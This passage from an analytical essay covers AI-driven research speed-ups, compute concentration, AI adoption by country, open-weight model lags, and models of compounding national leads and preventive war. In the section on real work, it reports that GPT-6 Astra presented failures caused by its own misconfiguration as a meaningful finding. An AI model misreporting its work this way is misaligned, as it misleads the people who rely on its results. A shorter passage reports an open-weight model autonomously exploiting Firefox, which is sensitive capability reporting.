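A much larger number comes from the staff themselves. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These are people's impressions of their own work, and they could be far too high. But even if they were right, research as a whole need not go 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves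 the rest as it was. The overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/12}$$

With $p = 0.55$, research goes about twice as fast. If AI became infinitely fast at the same 55 percent of the work, research would still go only about 2.2 times as fast, because people would still do the other 45 percent at the old pace. In this illustration, progress depends on whether AI can take over more kinds of work, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. Waiting for chips to finish an experiment can hold research back in the same way.

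A twofold acceleration could be a step up to a new steady pace, with every later milestone arriving in half the time. It could also be the early part of a runaway loop in which the multiplier keeps growing. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. People still direct the research, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work by AI would soon play a larger role.

All of this evidence warrants caution because Anthropic supplied the underlying data, including scores on its own version of Epoch's index, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the removed material had several plausible readings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of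 the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company's own classification does not measure how much faster its research has become. Sarma and colleagues had suggested a firmer trigger, writing that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off if AI systems came to substantially automate more than half of AI research. They expected laboratories to be reluctant to publish such measurements because they would worry about competitors and regulators.

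### Developers, customers and chips

Some of the widest gaps between firms open before a product goes on sale. Anthropic's researchers have been working with models that none of its customers can buy. When progress doubles in speed, a six-month head start gives a developer as much extra capability as a year's head start did before, even if its release schedule stays the same. An ordinary firm cannot close this gap by adopting AI faster, because it cannot use a model until the developer releases it.

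Few firms could afford to become AI developers themselves. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that a handful of companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. By comparison, the most ambitious single AI project of the 1980s, a database of common knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. The scale of today's spending doesn't show that it will pay off. Sarma and colleagues note that a firm might spend this much because it fears a competitor will succeed first, or because it has few other investments as attractive.

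Computing capacity is also concentrated by country. Using Epoch's new data on chip imports, Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of all AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries. The United States has roughly 4 percent of the world's people.

These shares come from the first edition of the data, so there are no earlier figures to show whether the concentration is increasing. The absolute gap is certainly growing. The computing capacity the world adds each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. If the world adds 100 units of computing power in one quarter and 200 in a quarter nine months later, and the shares stay the same, the American lead over China grows by 62 units in the earlier quarter and 124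 in the later one.

Epoch counts chips by the country where they end up, which can differ from the country where their users are. For example, a company in Nairobi may run its customer service on a computer in Virginia. The distribution of chips is therefore a poor guide to who uses AI, but a better guide to who could build the next generation of models or run millions of copies of the current one. It also indicates which governments have the chips within their jurisdiction.

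### Use by country

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular count of AI users by country. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other material) during the reporting period. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) describes the method, which starts with anonymised records from Microsoft's own software showing what share of computer users use AI. Microsoft then adjusts for how many people have a desktop computer and how much people in each country use phones instead.

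The figures below come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), except the latest world figure, which comes from IT-Online, a South African news site. The Global North broadly means the richer countries, and the Global South the poorer ones.

| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
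|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, with adoption growing nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South in late 2025. That is true in percentage points, since the North gained 1.8 and the South 1.0. But the South started from a lower base, so the two grew almost equally in relative terms, by 7.9 and 7.6 percent. In early 2026, the North pulled ahead in relative terms too, growing about 11 percent compared with 9 percent in the South.

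New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. When two countries follow this path a few years apart, the gap in percentage points widens for a while and later closes. A growing gap between North and South is therefore expected at this stage, even if the South is going to catch up. A steady rise in the ratio between them would be more worrying, but one small increase is too little to establish a trend.

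Shares also vary widely within each group. The United Arab Emirates leads the world, and its share rose from 64 percent in late 2025 to 70.1 percent in early 2026. Singapore was second in late 2025 at 60.9 percent. Norway, Ireland and France were all close to 48 percent in early 2026. South Africa ranked 46th of 147 economies at 23.1 percent. Its share had risen by two percentage points, more than the average for the South.

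At the other end, AI use was below 10 percent in some of the least developed countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, according to the first edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. The report estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics for using AI: electricity, an internet connection and computing. Use dropped off sharply in countries with an income per head below $20,000. Language mattered too. Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, had lower use than their income and internet access would predict.

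Better models can remove the language barrier. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* reports that South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest moves in early 2026, and attributes this partly to improved performance in Asian languages. A country can gain from such improvements without doing anything itself. But better models will not bring electricity to villages that lack it, so the poorest countries stand to gain least.

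The United States has most of the world's AI chips and several of the leading laboratories, yet it ranked only 21st in Microsoft's data, with 31.3 percent of working-age people using AI. On Ding's theory, widespread use matters more than invention, but this rank is only a weak warning for Washington because it barely reflects how heavily people use AI. Microsoft counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who runs AI all day. Comin and Mestieri's work suggests that heavy use of technology accounts for much of the gap between rich and poor countries. A country where a third of people use AI, many of them in demanding work, could therefore gain more from it than one where two-thirds use it occasionally.

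The figures are also least reliable where they are most needed, in countries where most people go online by phone, because the estimates there depend more on Microsoft's adjustments and less on direct observation. Microsoft sells AI products, and its results rest on its own private data. Its *Global AI adoption in 2025* acknowledges that the measure is imperfect and says that the company plans to add others. The broad pattern, with richer countries well ahead, is probably reliable, but a difference of a few percentage points between two neighbours may not be.

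### How far open-weight models lag

A country without a leading laboratory can use an open-weight model instead of renting its AI from abroad. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. The further open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, the more a country gives up by using them.

Epoch AI's published scores allow a simple estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each notable open-weight model, one can count the months between its release and that of the first closed model that scored higher.

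| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First closed model to score higher | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 |

Open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by one to seven months, with no clear trend. These figures are rough, and the margin of error on Kimi K3's score alone means its lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months. Since Kimi K3 came out, the best closed score has risen by more than 11 points, which is over nine months of progress at the recent rate. Unless open-weight models have made a similar jump, the lag is now longer.

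Measuring the lag from release dates also makes it look shorter than it is, because a laboratory may have used a model internally for months before releasing it, as Anthropic has done with its recent models. A developer can also train a model to do well on popular tests, and its scores will then overstate how useful it is for other work.

Still, a lag of several months is short compared with the decades that steamships and tractors took to reach many countries. Chinese companies made all four models in the table, although China has received only about a seventh as much computing power as the United States since 2022. So far, the large US lead in chips has not produced a comparable lead in the quality of its best model. Chips matter more for how much work a country can get out of a model. A country with seven times the computing power can run seven times as many copies at once, whether to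 write software, test drug candidates or search for weaknesses in a rival's networks.

Open-weight models also spread dangerous abilities. Epoch's researchers gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, the published security fixes for the Firefox browser and had it work out how to attack users who had not yet received them. In an offline test, the model broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues say such attacks once required considerable time and expertise, or access to a restricted model. The researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome, but a small state or a criminal group could now afford such an attack on some widely used software.

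### Why access is not productive use

An attacker needs to succeed only once and can discard the failures. Failures matter more in most paid work, because a client or colleague relies on every part of the result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested how close leading models come to that standard. They gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results against the requirements they set for a human employee.

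The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the employee standard either.

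Epoch is one small research organisation, and its standards may be stricter than those of many offices. But Astra's mistake shows why two firms can get very different value from the same model. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report, but only four to check and repair an AI draft of it. A firm that employs such an analyst saves six hours, while a firm without one gets a draft that looks finished and may not discover the errors until it has acted on them. The firm that already has skilled people gains more, and the same is likely to be true of countries.

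Because people have to check AI output, productivity also may not rise smoothly with test scores. When a model gets 90 percent of a task right, someone may still have to read all of its work, so most of the saving comes once the output is good enough to use unread. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effect of AI to grow as more tasks reach that point. If they are right, slow gains today are weak evidence that gains will stay slow, because many tasks could reach it within a short time.

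Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Epoch's staff could safely hand the job over because they had made enough charts themselves to recognise a good one.

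## When an early lead compounds without an intelligence explosion

A country that uses AI heavily earns more from it and learns more about how to use it, and both can help it get further ahead. Other countries copy what it does and try to catch up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when the leader gains faster than the others catch up. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening a leader's income gap over a follower.

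A country has a decisive economic advantage if its lead keeps reinforcing itself, whatever the lead's current size. A country only 10 percent richer than its rival can therefore have one, while a country ten times as rich doesn't if the rival is gaining on it. The term also doesn't imply that the leader can coerce anyone, and Sytsma leaves open whether the income would turn into military or political power.

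### Two blocs and three gaps

The model contains a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or an alliance. Both make a single good from capital and labour, and AI can replace people at any task, so a shortage of workers never limits output. The income gap between the two is

$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the leader's value minus the logarithm of the follower's. A gap of zero means parity, 0.69 means a twofold lead and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead. $\Delta y$ is the gap in income per person, and $\Delta\kappa$ is the gap in capital per person, excluding AI hardware. $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, set at 0.3. $\Delta x$ is the gap in technology quality, meaning how much each unit of human or machine labour produces. $\Delta z$ is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI adds to each person's labour.

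Suppose the leader's technology is 20 percent better than the follower's and AI gives it 50 percent more labour per person. With the same capital, the leader's income is about 1.5 times the follower's. Its higher productivity then attracts investment, and once capital has fully adjusted, its income is 1.8 times the follower's (1.2 × 1.5). Sytsma runs the model with both instant and slow capital adjustment.

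Three more equations describe how the gaps change. A dot marks a yearly rate of change, and $\Delta h$ is the gap in hardware capacity, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run AI.

$$\Delta\dot{x} = \phi + \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\Delta\dot{z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\Delta z - \tau\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\, 0)$$

$$\Delta\dot{h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\Delta h$$

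| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$, $\xi$, $\psi$ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| $\lambda_x$ | How the technology gap changes by itself: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI helps the leader build better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
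| $\lambda_h$ | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | How much a lead in using AI improves the leader's technology | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho$ | How much a lead in technology increases the leader's use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | How much a lead in income adds to the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 |

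The first equation uses the smaller of $\Delta z$ and $\Delta h$ because a country learns only from the AI it can run. The last term of the second equation is zero until the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and then pulls deployment back.

Sytsma based the range for $\lambda_z$ on smartphone adoption, which took four years to rise from 10 to 50 percent, and the range for $\lambda_h$ on how long chip plants and data centres take to build. The range for $\mu$ corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, and the upper end is a wartime level of effort. He had no evidence for $\beta$ and $\rho$, so he let them vary from no effect to a very strong one.

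### Two ways for a lead to feed itself

In this model, an intelligence explosion means that $\lambda_x$ is positive, so a technology gap widens by itself. But a lead can compound even when all three $\lambda$s are negative and every gap would close if left alone.

Take first a world with plenty of hardware, after the head start has faded. The technology and deployment equations become

$$\Delta\dot{x} = \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z, \qquad \Delta\dot{z} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\Delta z$$

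Imagine holding the technology gap fixed. It pushes the deployment gap up until the follower's catching up cancels the push, which happens at $\Delta z = \rho\,\Delta x/|\lambda_z|$. Now let the technology gap move again. It grows if learning from deployment, $\beta\,\Delta z$, exceeds what the follower recovers by copying, $|\lambda_x|\Delta x$. Putting the first result into the second gives

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

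The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, the loop in which use improves the technology and better technology leads to more use. The right side is the strength of catching up, which is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can't increase its use of AI just because its technology is better. It first has to buy more hardware, and it pays for this out of its higher income. With capital that adjusts at once, the income gap is $\Delta x + \Delta h$, so

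$$\Delta\dot{x} = \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta\dot{h} = \mu\,\Delta x + (\lambda_h+\mu)\Delta h$$

The same reasoning gives the condition for a growing lead:

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$$

The extra $\mu$ on the right comes from the hardware-reinvestment loop, in which income from hardware buys more hardware and offsets some of the gap's natural decline. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead, because the poorer follower has less to spend on the same scarce equipment.

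When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't remove the danger, because it has no effect on whether the technology and deployment gaps widen.

### Four examples

Sytsma gives values for four imagined futures, each starting with the same six-month head start. The last column below is calculated by putting his values into the equations, and shows the eventual growth rate of the income ratio, compounded continuously.

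| Case | $\lambda_x$, $\lambda_z$, $\lambda_h$ | $\beta$ | $\rho$ | $\mu$ | Change in the log income gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | all −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −22% |
| Stable gap | all −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −2% |
| Development flywheel | all −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +15% |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | +14% |

In the stable-gap case hardware is scarce, so the second condition applies. The loop has a strength of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, and catching up has a strength of 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. The lead therefore shrinks, but its logarithm takes about 32 years to halve. A leader twice as rich as its follower would still be about 1.6 times as rich twenty years later. Such a slow decline may matter as much for the claim about gradual destabilisation as the cases that diverge, because relations between states can go badly wrong in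 32 years even if the gap is mathematically stable.

The stable gap also depends on the chip shortage. If hardware were plentiful, the first condition would apply instead, and the lead would grow by about 13 percent a year, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is well above 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225.

The development-flywheel case soon runs short of hardware, so despite its name it ends up in the reinvestment loop. There, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 exceeds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the log gap grows by about 15 percent a year. The log gap therefore doubles every four and a half years, which squares the income ratio. A leader that starts 1.5 times as rich is 2.25 times as rich after four and a half years, 5 times after nine, and 26 times after thirteen and a half.

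The gap in growth rates widens in the same way. At a ratio of 1.5, the leader grows about 6 percentage points a year faster than the follower, which is fast but imaginable. At a ratio of five it grows about 25 points faster, and at seven about 30. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as 30 percent a year, ten times the world's average since 1900. So the flywheel can start at the pace of an incremental takeoff and still produce a runaway lead, but if nothing interrupts it, growth eventually becomes as extreme as an intelligence explosion would bring.

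### What 4,000 simulations found

Because so many of the values are guesses, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table of symbols. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and with slow capital.

The lead faded in 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the set-up. A longer head start barely changed this share but made the diverging runs more extreme. The share of runs that reached a hundredfold income gap within twenty years rose from 39 percent with slow capital and a three-month head start to 62 percent with fast capital and a two-year head start. To reach that gap from parity, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for twenty years.

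A hundredfold gap emerged in 2,024 runs, 96 percent of which included self-reinforcing technology. Of the 82 runs that reached it without such technology, 80 did so through the hardware-reinvestment loop and two through the development flywheel alone. The flywheel is rarely enough by itself because growing use of AI soon runs into hardware limits. A shorter online account, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

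These percentages depend heavily on how Sytsma drew the values. He chose $\lambda_x$ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Every run with a positive $\lambda_x$ diverges, because the other values can never outweigh it within their ranges. The share of runs that diverge, roughly four in five, therefore mostly reflects the choice of range and is weak evidence of how likely divergence is in the real world. If the range had stopped at 0.30, only half the runs would have contained an intelligence explosion.

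Of roughly 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing technology, 1,942, or nearly four in five, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 without it, about 840 converged, about 570 diverged more slowly, and 82, or one in eighteen, reached a hundredfold gap. Across both groups, in the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after twenty years.

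The upper limit of 0.50 is also less reliable than it looks. Sytsma took an estimate that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast. He assumed that half of that progress matters for technology quality and that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up after the follower copies it, which gave about 0.53. But 0.53 is the amount the leader gains each year, whereas $\lambda_x$ is that gain divided by the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A leader that gained a constant amount each year would still pull away, but its growth advantage would not increase with its lead.

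### Stepping in once the gap is fivefold

Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tested whether the follower could have prevented a gap that large by acting when it first reached fivefold. In a package he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to add hardware. The medium version cuts $\beta$ and $\mu$ by a fifth, raises $\tau$ by 40 percent, and lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.04 and $\lambda_h$ by 0.02. In a milder package, ecosystem containment, the follower uses standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

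| Share of hundredfold gaps averted by year 20 | Without self-reinforcing technology | With self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |

Medium denial averted 67.5 percent of the outcomes that came from accumulation, and almost none of those that involved an intelligence explosion. This makes sense because cutting off hardware breaks a feedback loop that runs through hardware, but does much less to one that runs inside a laboratory. However, the model's assumptions partly determine the size of the difference. Medium denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.04, which makes it negative only in the lowest 8 percent of its positive range, so it could end few intelligence explosions whatever its other effects. The 67.5 percent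 figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

In a run counted as "averted", divergence may only be postponed. The development-flywheel case still diverges under medium denial because its loop has a strength of 0.058, compared with 0.034 for catching up. The log gap grows by about 5.5 percent a year instead of 15, so the lead takes about 19 years instead of 7 to grow from fivefold to hundredfold. The run would probably count as a success at year 20, although the leader would still be pulling away.

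Sytsma concludes that the timing of an intervention matters more than its strength. This fits the intelligence-explosion runs, where strong denial averted about a quarter of the outcomes if it began early but less than an eighth if it began at a fivefold gap. It fits the accumulation runs less well, because there strong denial was about equally effective across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it was three times as successful as weak denial. A government facing the slower process could wait for better evidence, provided it could act forcefully later.

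It might not be able to. In the simulations a follower with a fifth of the leader's income manages to restrict what the leader can buy and build. This is possible only if the follower or its allies control something the leader needs, such as a step in making chips. (Actual controls on AI chips have mostly run the other way, with the leading country restricting its rival.)

### How strong the feedback would have to be

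The case for a compounding lead without an intelligence explosion depends mainly on $\beta$, for which there is no evidence. In the development-flywheel case $\beta$ is 0.9, so if a country ran twice as much AI labour as its rival, its technology would become about 87 percent better relative to the rival's within a year, before any copying. With $\beta$ at 0.2 the yearly gain would be about 15 percent, which is still far more than American factories achieved in the 1920s, when electrification raised their productivity by a little over 5 percent a year. Values near the top of the range seem very unlikely for gradual progress. It would be strange if having twice as many customers nearly doubled the productivity of a whole economy every year, even though a laboratory does learn from its customers.

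The reinvestment loop also requires a lot of money. Suppose each gap closes by 15 percent a year when left alone. With $\beta$ at its maximum of 1, the lead compounds only if $\mu$ is above about 0.02, which on Sytsma's scale means spending 2 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the threshold rises to about 6.4 percent. Sytsma estimates worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4 percent of world output. The leading country spends a larger share of its own output, and that share could keep rising, so 2 percent is within reach, but 6 percent would require something closer to a national mobilisation.

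Recent evidence suggests that having more computing hardware has only a weak effect on model quality. China has far less AI computing power than the United States, yet its best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by only months. *Decisive Economic Advantage* grants that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 seemed to match American models at a fraction of the cost, but argues that efficient models don't close gaps in deployment or infrastructure. This is fair, since the country with more chips can still run more copies of an equally good model. But for reinvestment to compound the lead, those extra copies must improve the leader's technology, and there is little sign so far that they do.

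In the model, catching up never gets stronger as the gap grows. A follower twenty times poorer than the leader closes the same fraction of its gap each year as one that is 10 percent poorer, although it has far more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up did get stronger, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it would be very large by then. Past followers such as Japan and South Korea grew fast because they had so much existing technology to copy. But other countries never caught up, and in the poorest ones a wide gap may come with weak schools and power grids that make copying harder.

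The smartphone evidence, by contrast, probably understates how long the deployment gap will last. It describes how fast people took up one product, while the gap in how intensively countries use technology has lasted through two centuries of inventions. If the deployment gap closes more slowly than Sytsma assumes, the development flywheel can start with less feedback.

The model also leaves out trade, allies and third countries. A leader that sells AI services abroad raises its customers' productivity along with its own, and a follower cut off by one supplier could turn to another. But a leader with allies can draw on their factories and chips. The governments in the model also can't change course in response to each other, apart from the interventions Sytsma adds by hand. His results are best read as a list of conditions for a compounding lead. Analysts can use them to ask how much a country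 is reinvesting, or how much it learns from use, instead of arguing about whether AI leads last in general.

### Leads in ideas and leads in years

In 2019, before Sytsma's model, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. A few months afterwards he realised that a central step in his argument was wrong, and he later explained the argument and the error in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

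He started from the Industrial Revolution, when a 30-year lead in technology was probably enough for one country to conquer the rest of the world, because weapons changed so quickly that old fleets and armies were nearly useless against new ones. If AI brings a similar transformation 10 to 100 times as fast, he reasoned, a lead of 4 months to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are common in technology. A company could perhaps keep such a lead for the few years that mattered by keeping its discoveries secret while using everything that others published.

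The mistake was to assume that a lead measured in years stays the same length when everyone speeds up. Suppose a company has 300 more ideas than its rival, which discovers 100 a year. The company is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the rival discovers 1,000 ideas a year, and the company's 300 extra ideas give it a lead of less than four months. The lead needed for dominance shrinks tenfold, from 30 years to 3, but the company's own lead shrinks tenfold too, so it still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

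The company could keep its three-year lead if it sped up through its own secret discoveries, because its lead in ideas would then grow as fast as the pace of progress. The review compares this to two cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in seconds stays the same. If nine-tenths of the acceleration comes from public knowledge, though, that knowledge acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

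Kokotajlo's correction applies to Sytsma's flywheel too, since the flywheel works only if the leader keeps most of its gains to itself. It also distinguishes a lead in time from a lead in ability. Open-weight models have stayed roughly the same number of months behind the best closed ones while AI has improved quickly. But if progress accelerates, the same number of months will contain a larger difference in ability, which is what matters when comparing armies or research programmes.

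The correction weakens the argument more for companies than for countries. A large country produces much of its own progress, so less of its acceleration comes from progress it shares with everyone else. The review quotes Paul Christiano, who expected a gradual takeoff, agreeing that a major power could plausibly pull ahead far enough to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo still thought that a company might be able to dominate if it gained control of a government from within, or if it did about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he offered no calculation for that figure.

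### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might not need a secret lead in technology if its economy simply grew much larger than everyone else's. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But once AI and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on building more workers, who produce more output. Davidson thinks growth rates would then keep rising, and that a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. (He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.) In his simplest version, an economy of initial size $Y_0$ follows

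$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $k$ is a constant and the growth rate at any moment is $kY$. Take two economies of size 60 and 40, growing at first by 6 and 4 percent a year. After ten years their sizes are 150 and 67. After fifteen they are 600 and 100, and the larger one has gone from 60 to 86 percent of the total. The equation soon gives infinite output, so it can only describe a stretch of growth before some physical limit takes over.

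Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and he thinks either the United States or China could pass half by leading in AI. The leader would also depend on foreign suppliers, especially for chips. Replacing them could cut output sharply, but in a fast-growing economy the loss might be brief.

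He finds copying the most serious objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, while others can learn from its products, hire people who know the work or train their own models on its AI's answers. The leader's companies would also have strong reasons to help them. An American AI system could design better robots, but many of the factories that could build them are in Germany and elsewhere, and competing American firms would want to sell their services there. The new machines would then be abroad and help build the next generation there.

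Forethought therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if its government made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, including by blocking profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. But such a bloc could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to start, though a shared ideology might reassure them.

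A comment on the LessWrong forum, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, argues that copying would become much harder once AI systems did the research, because no people would know the important secrets and a rival would have no one to recruit as a spy. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But this argument concerns a head start in an intelligence explosion. In an incremental takeoff, thousands of people would keep working with the technology for years, in firms that compete for foreign customers, and secrets would be about as hard to keep as they are now.

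## When a shift in power gives states a reason to attack or sabotage

A government that expects a rival's lead to keep growing has a reason to act soon, while it is still relatively strong. Even then, war is usually a poor choice. It destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that one reason states sometimes fail to settle is the commitment problem: no court can enforce the deal, so the side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to honour it.

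Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's article as a standard example of how a shift in power can lead to conflict even when neither side is hiding anything. The result can be a preventive war, in which a state attacks now to avoid facing a stronger rival later.

### Why the bargain fails

Suppose two states, one rising and one declining, divide a prize worth 1 in each of several rounds. The prize could be influence over a region or a share of some trade. The declining state would win a war today with probability $p$. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.05, and the winner keeps all the remaining prizes. In every round the rising state proposes a split, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war.

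In a two-round example, $p$ is 0.7 in the first round and 0.3 in the second. If the declining state fights immediately, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.35. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole first prize, which is 1. In the second round it could expect only 0.3 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.25 from a war, so the rising state will offer it only 0.25. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.25, less than the 1.35 from fighting immediately, so the declining state attacks.

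Both states could do better than this. If the rising state handed over 0.7 in each round, the declining state would get 1.4 in total instead of 1.35. The rising state would keep 0.6, which is what it could expect from a war before subtracting its costs. But in the second round, the rising state would have no reason to hand over 0.7 when 0.25 is enough to prevent a war. The declining state can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe a promise of 0.7 in both rounds.

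A slower decline does not necessarily help. The table adds three cases with five rounds, all starting with $p$ at 0.7.

| How $p$ falls | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, from 0.7 to 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Five rounds, to 0.3 straight after the first | 3.45 | 2.15 |
| Five rounds, by 0.1 a round to 0.3 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| Five rounds, by 0.05 a round to 0.5 | 3.45 | 3.55 |

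When $p$ falls by 0.1 a round, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 5 − 0.05 = 3.45 from fighting at once. If it waits one round, it gets at most 1 now plus the value of a war in the second round, 0.6 × 4 − 0.05 = 2.35, for a total of 3.35. It still attacks, even though the decline is a quarter as fast as in the two-round case, because it now has four later prizes to lose instead of one. The rising state can offer enough to keep the peace only when $p$ falls by 0.05 a round.

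In general, the declining state attacks if

$$d\,(n-1) > 1-p$$

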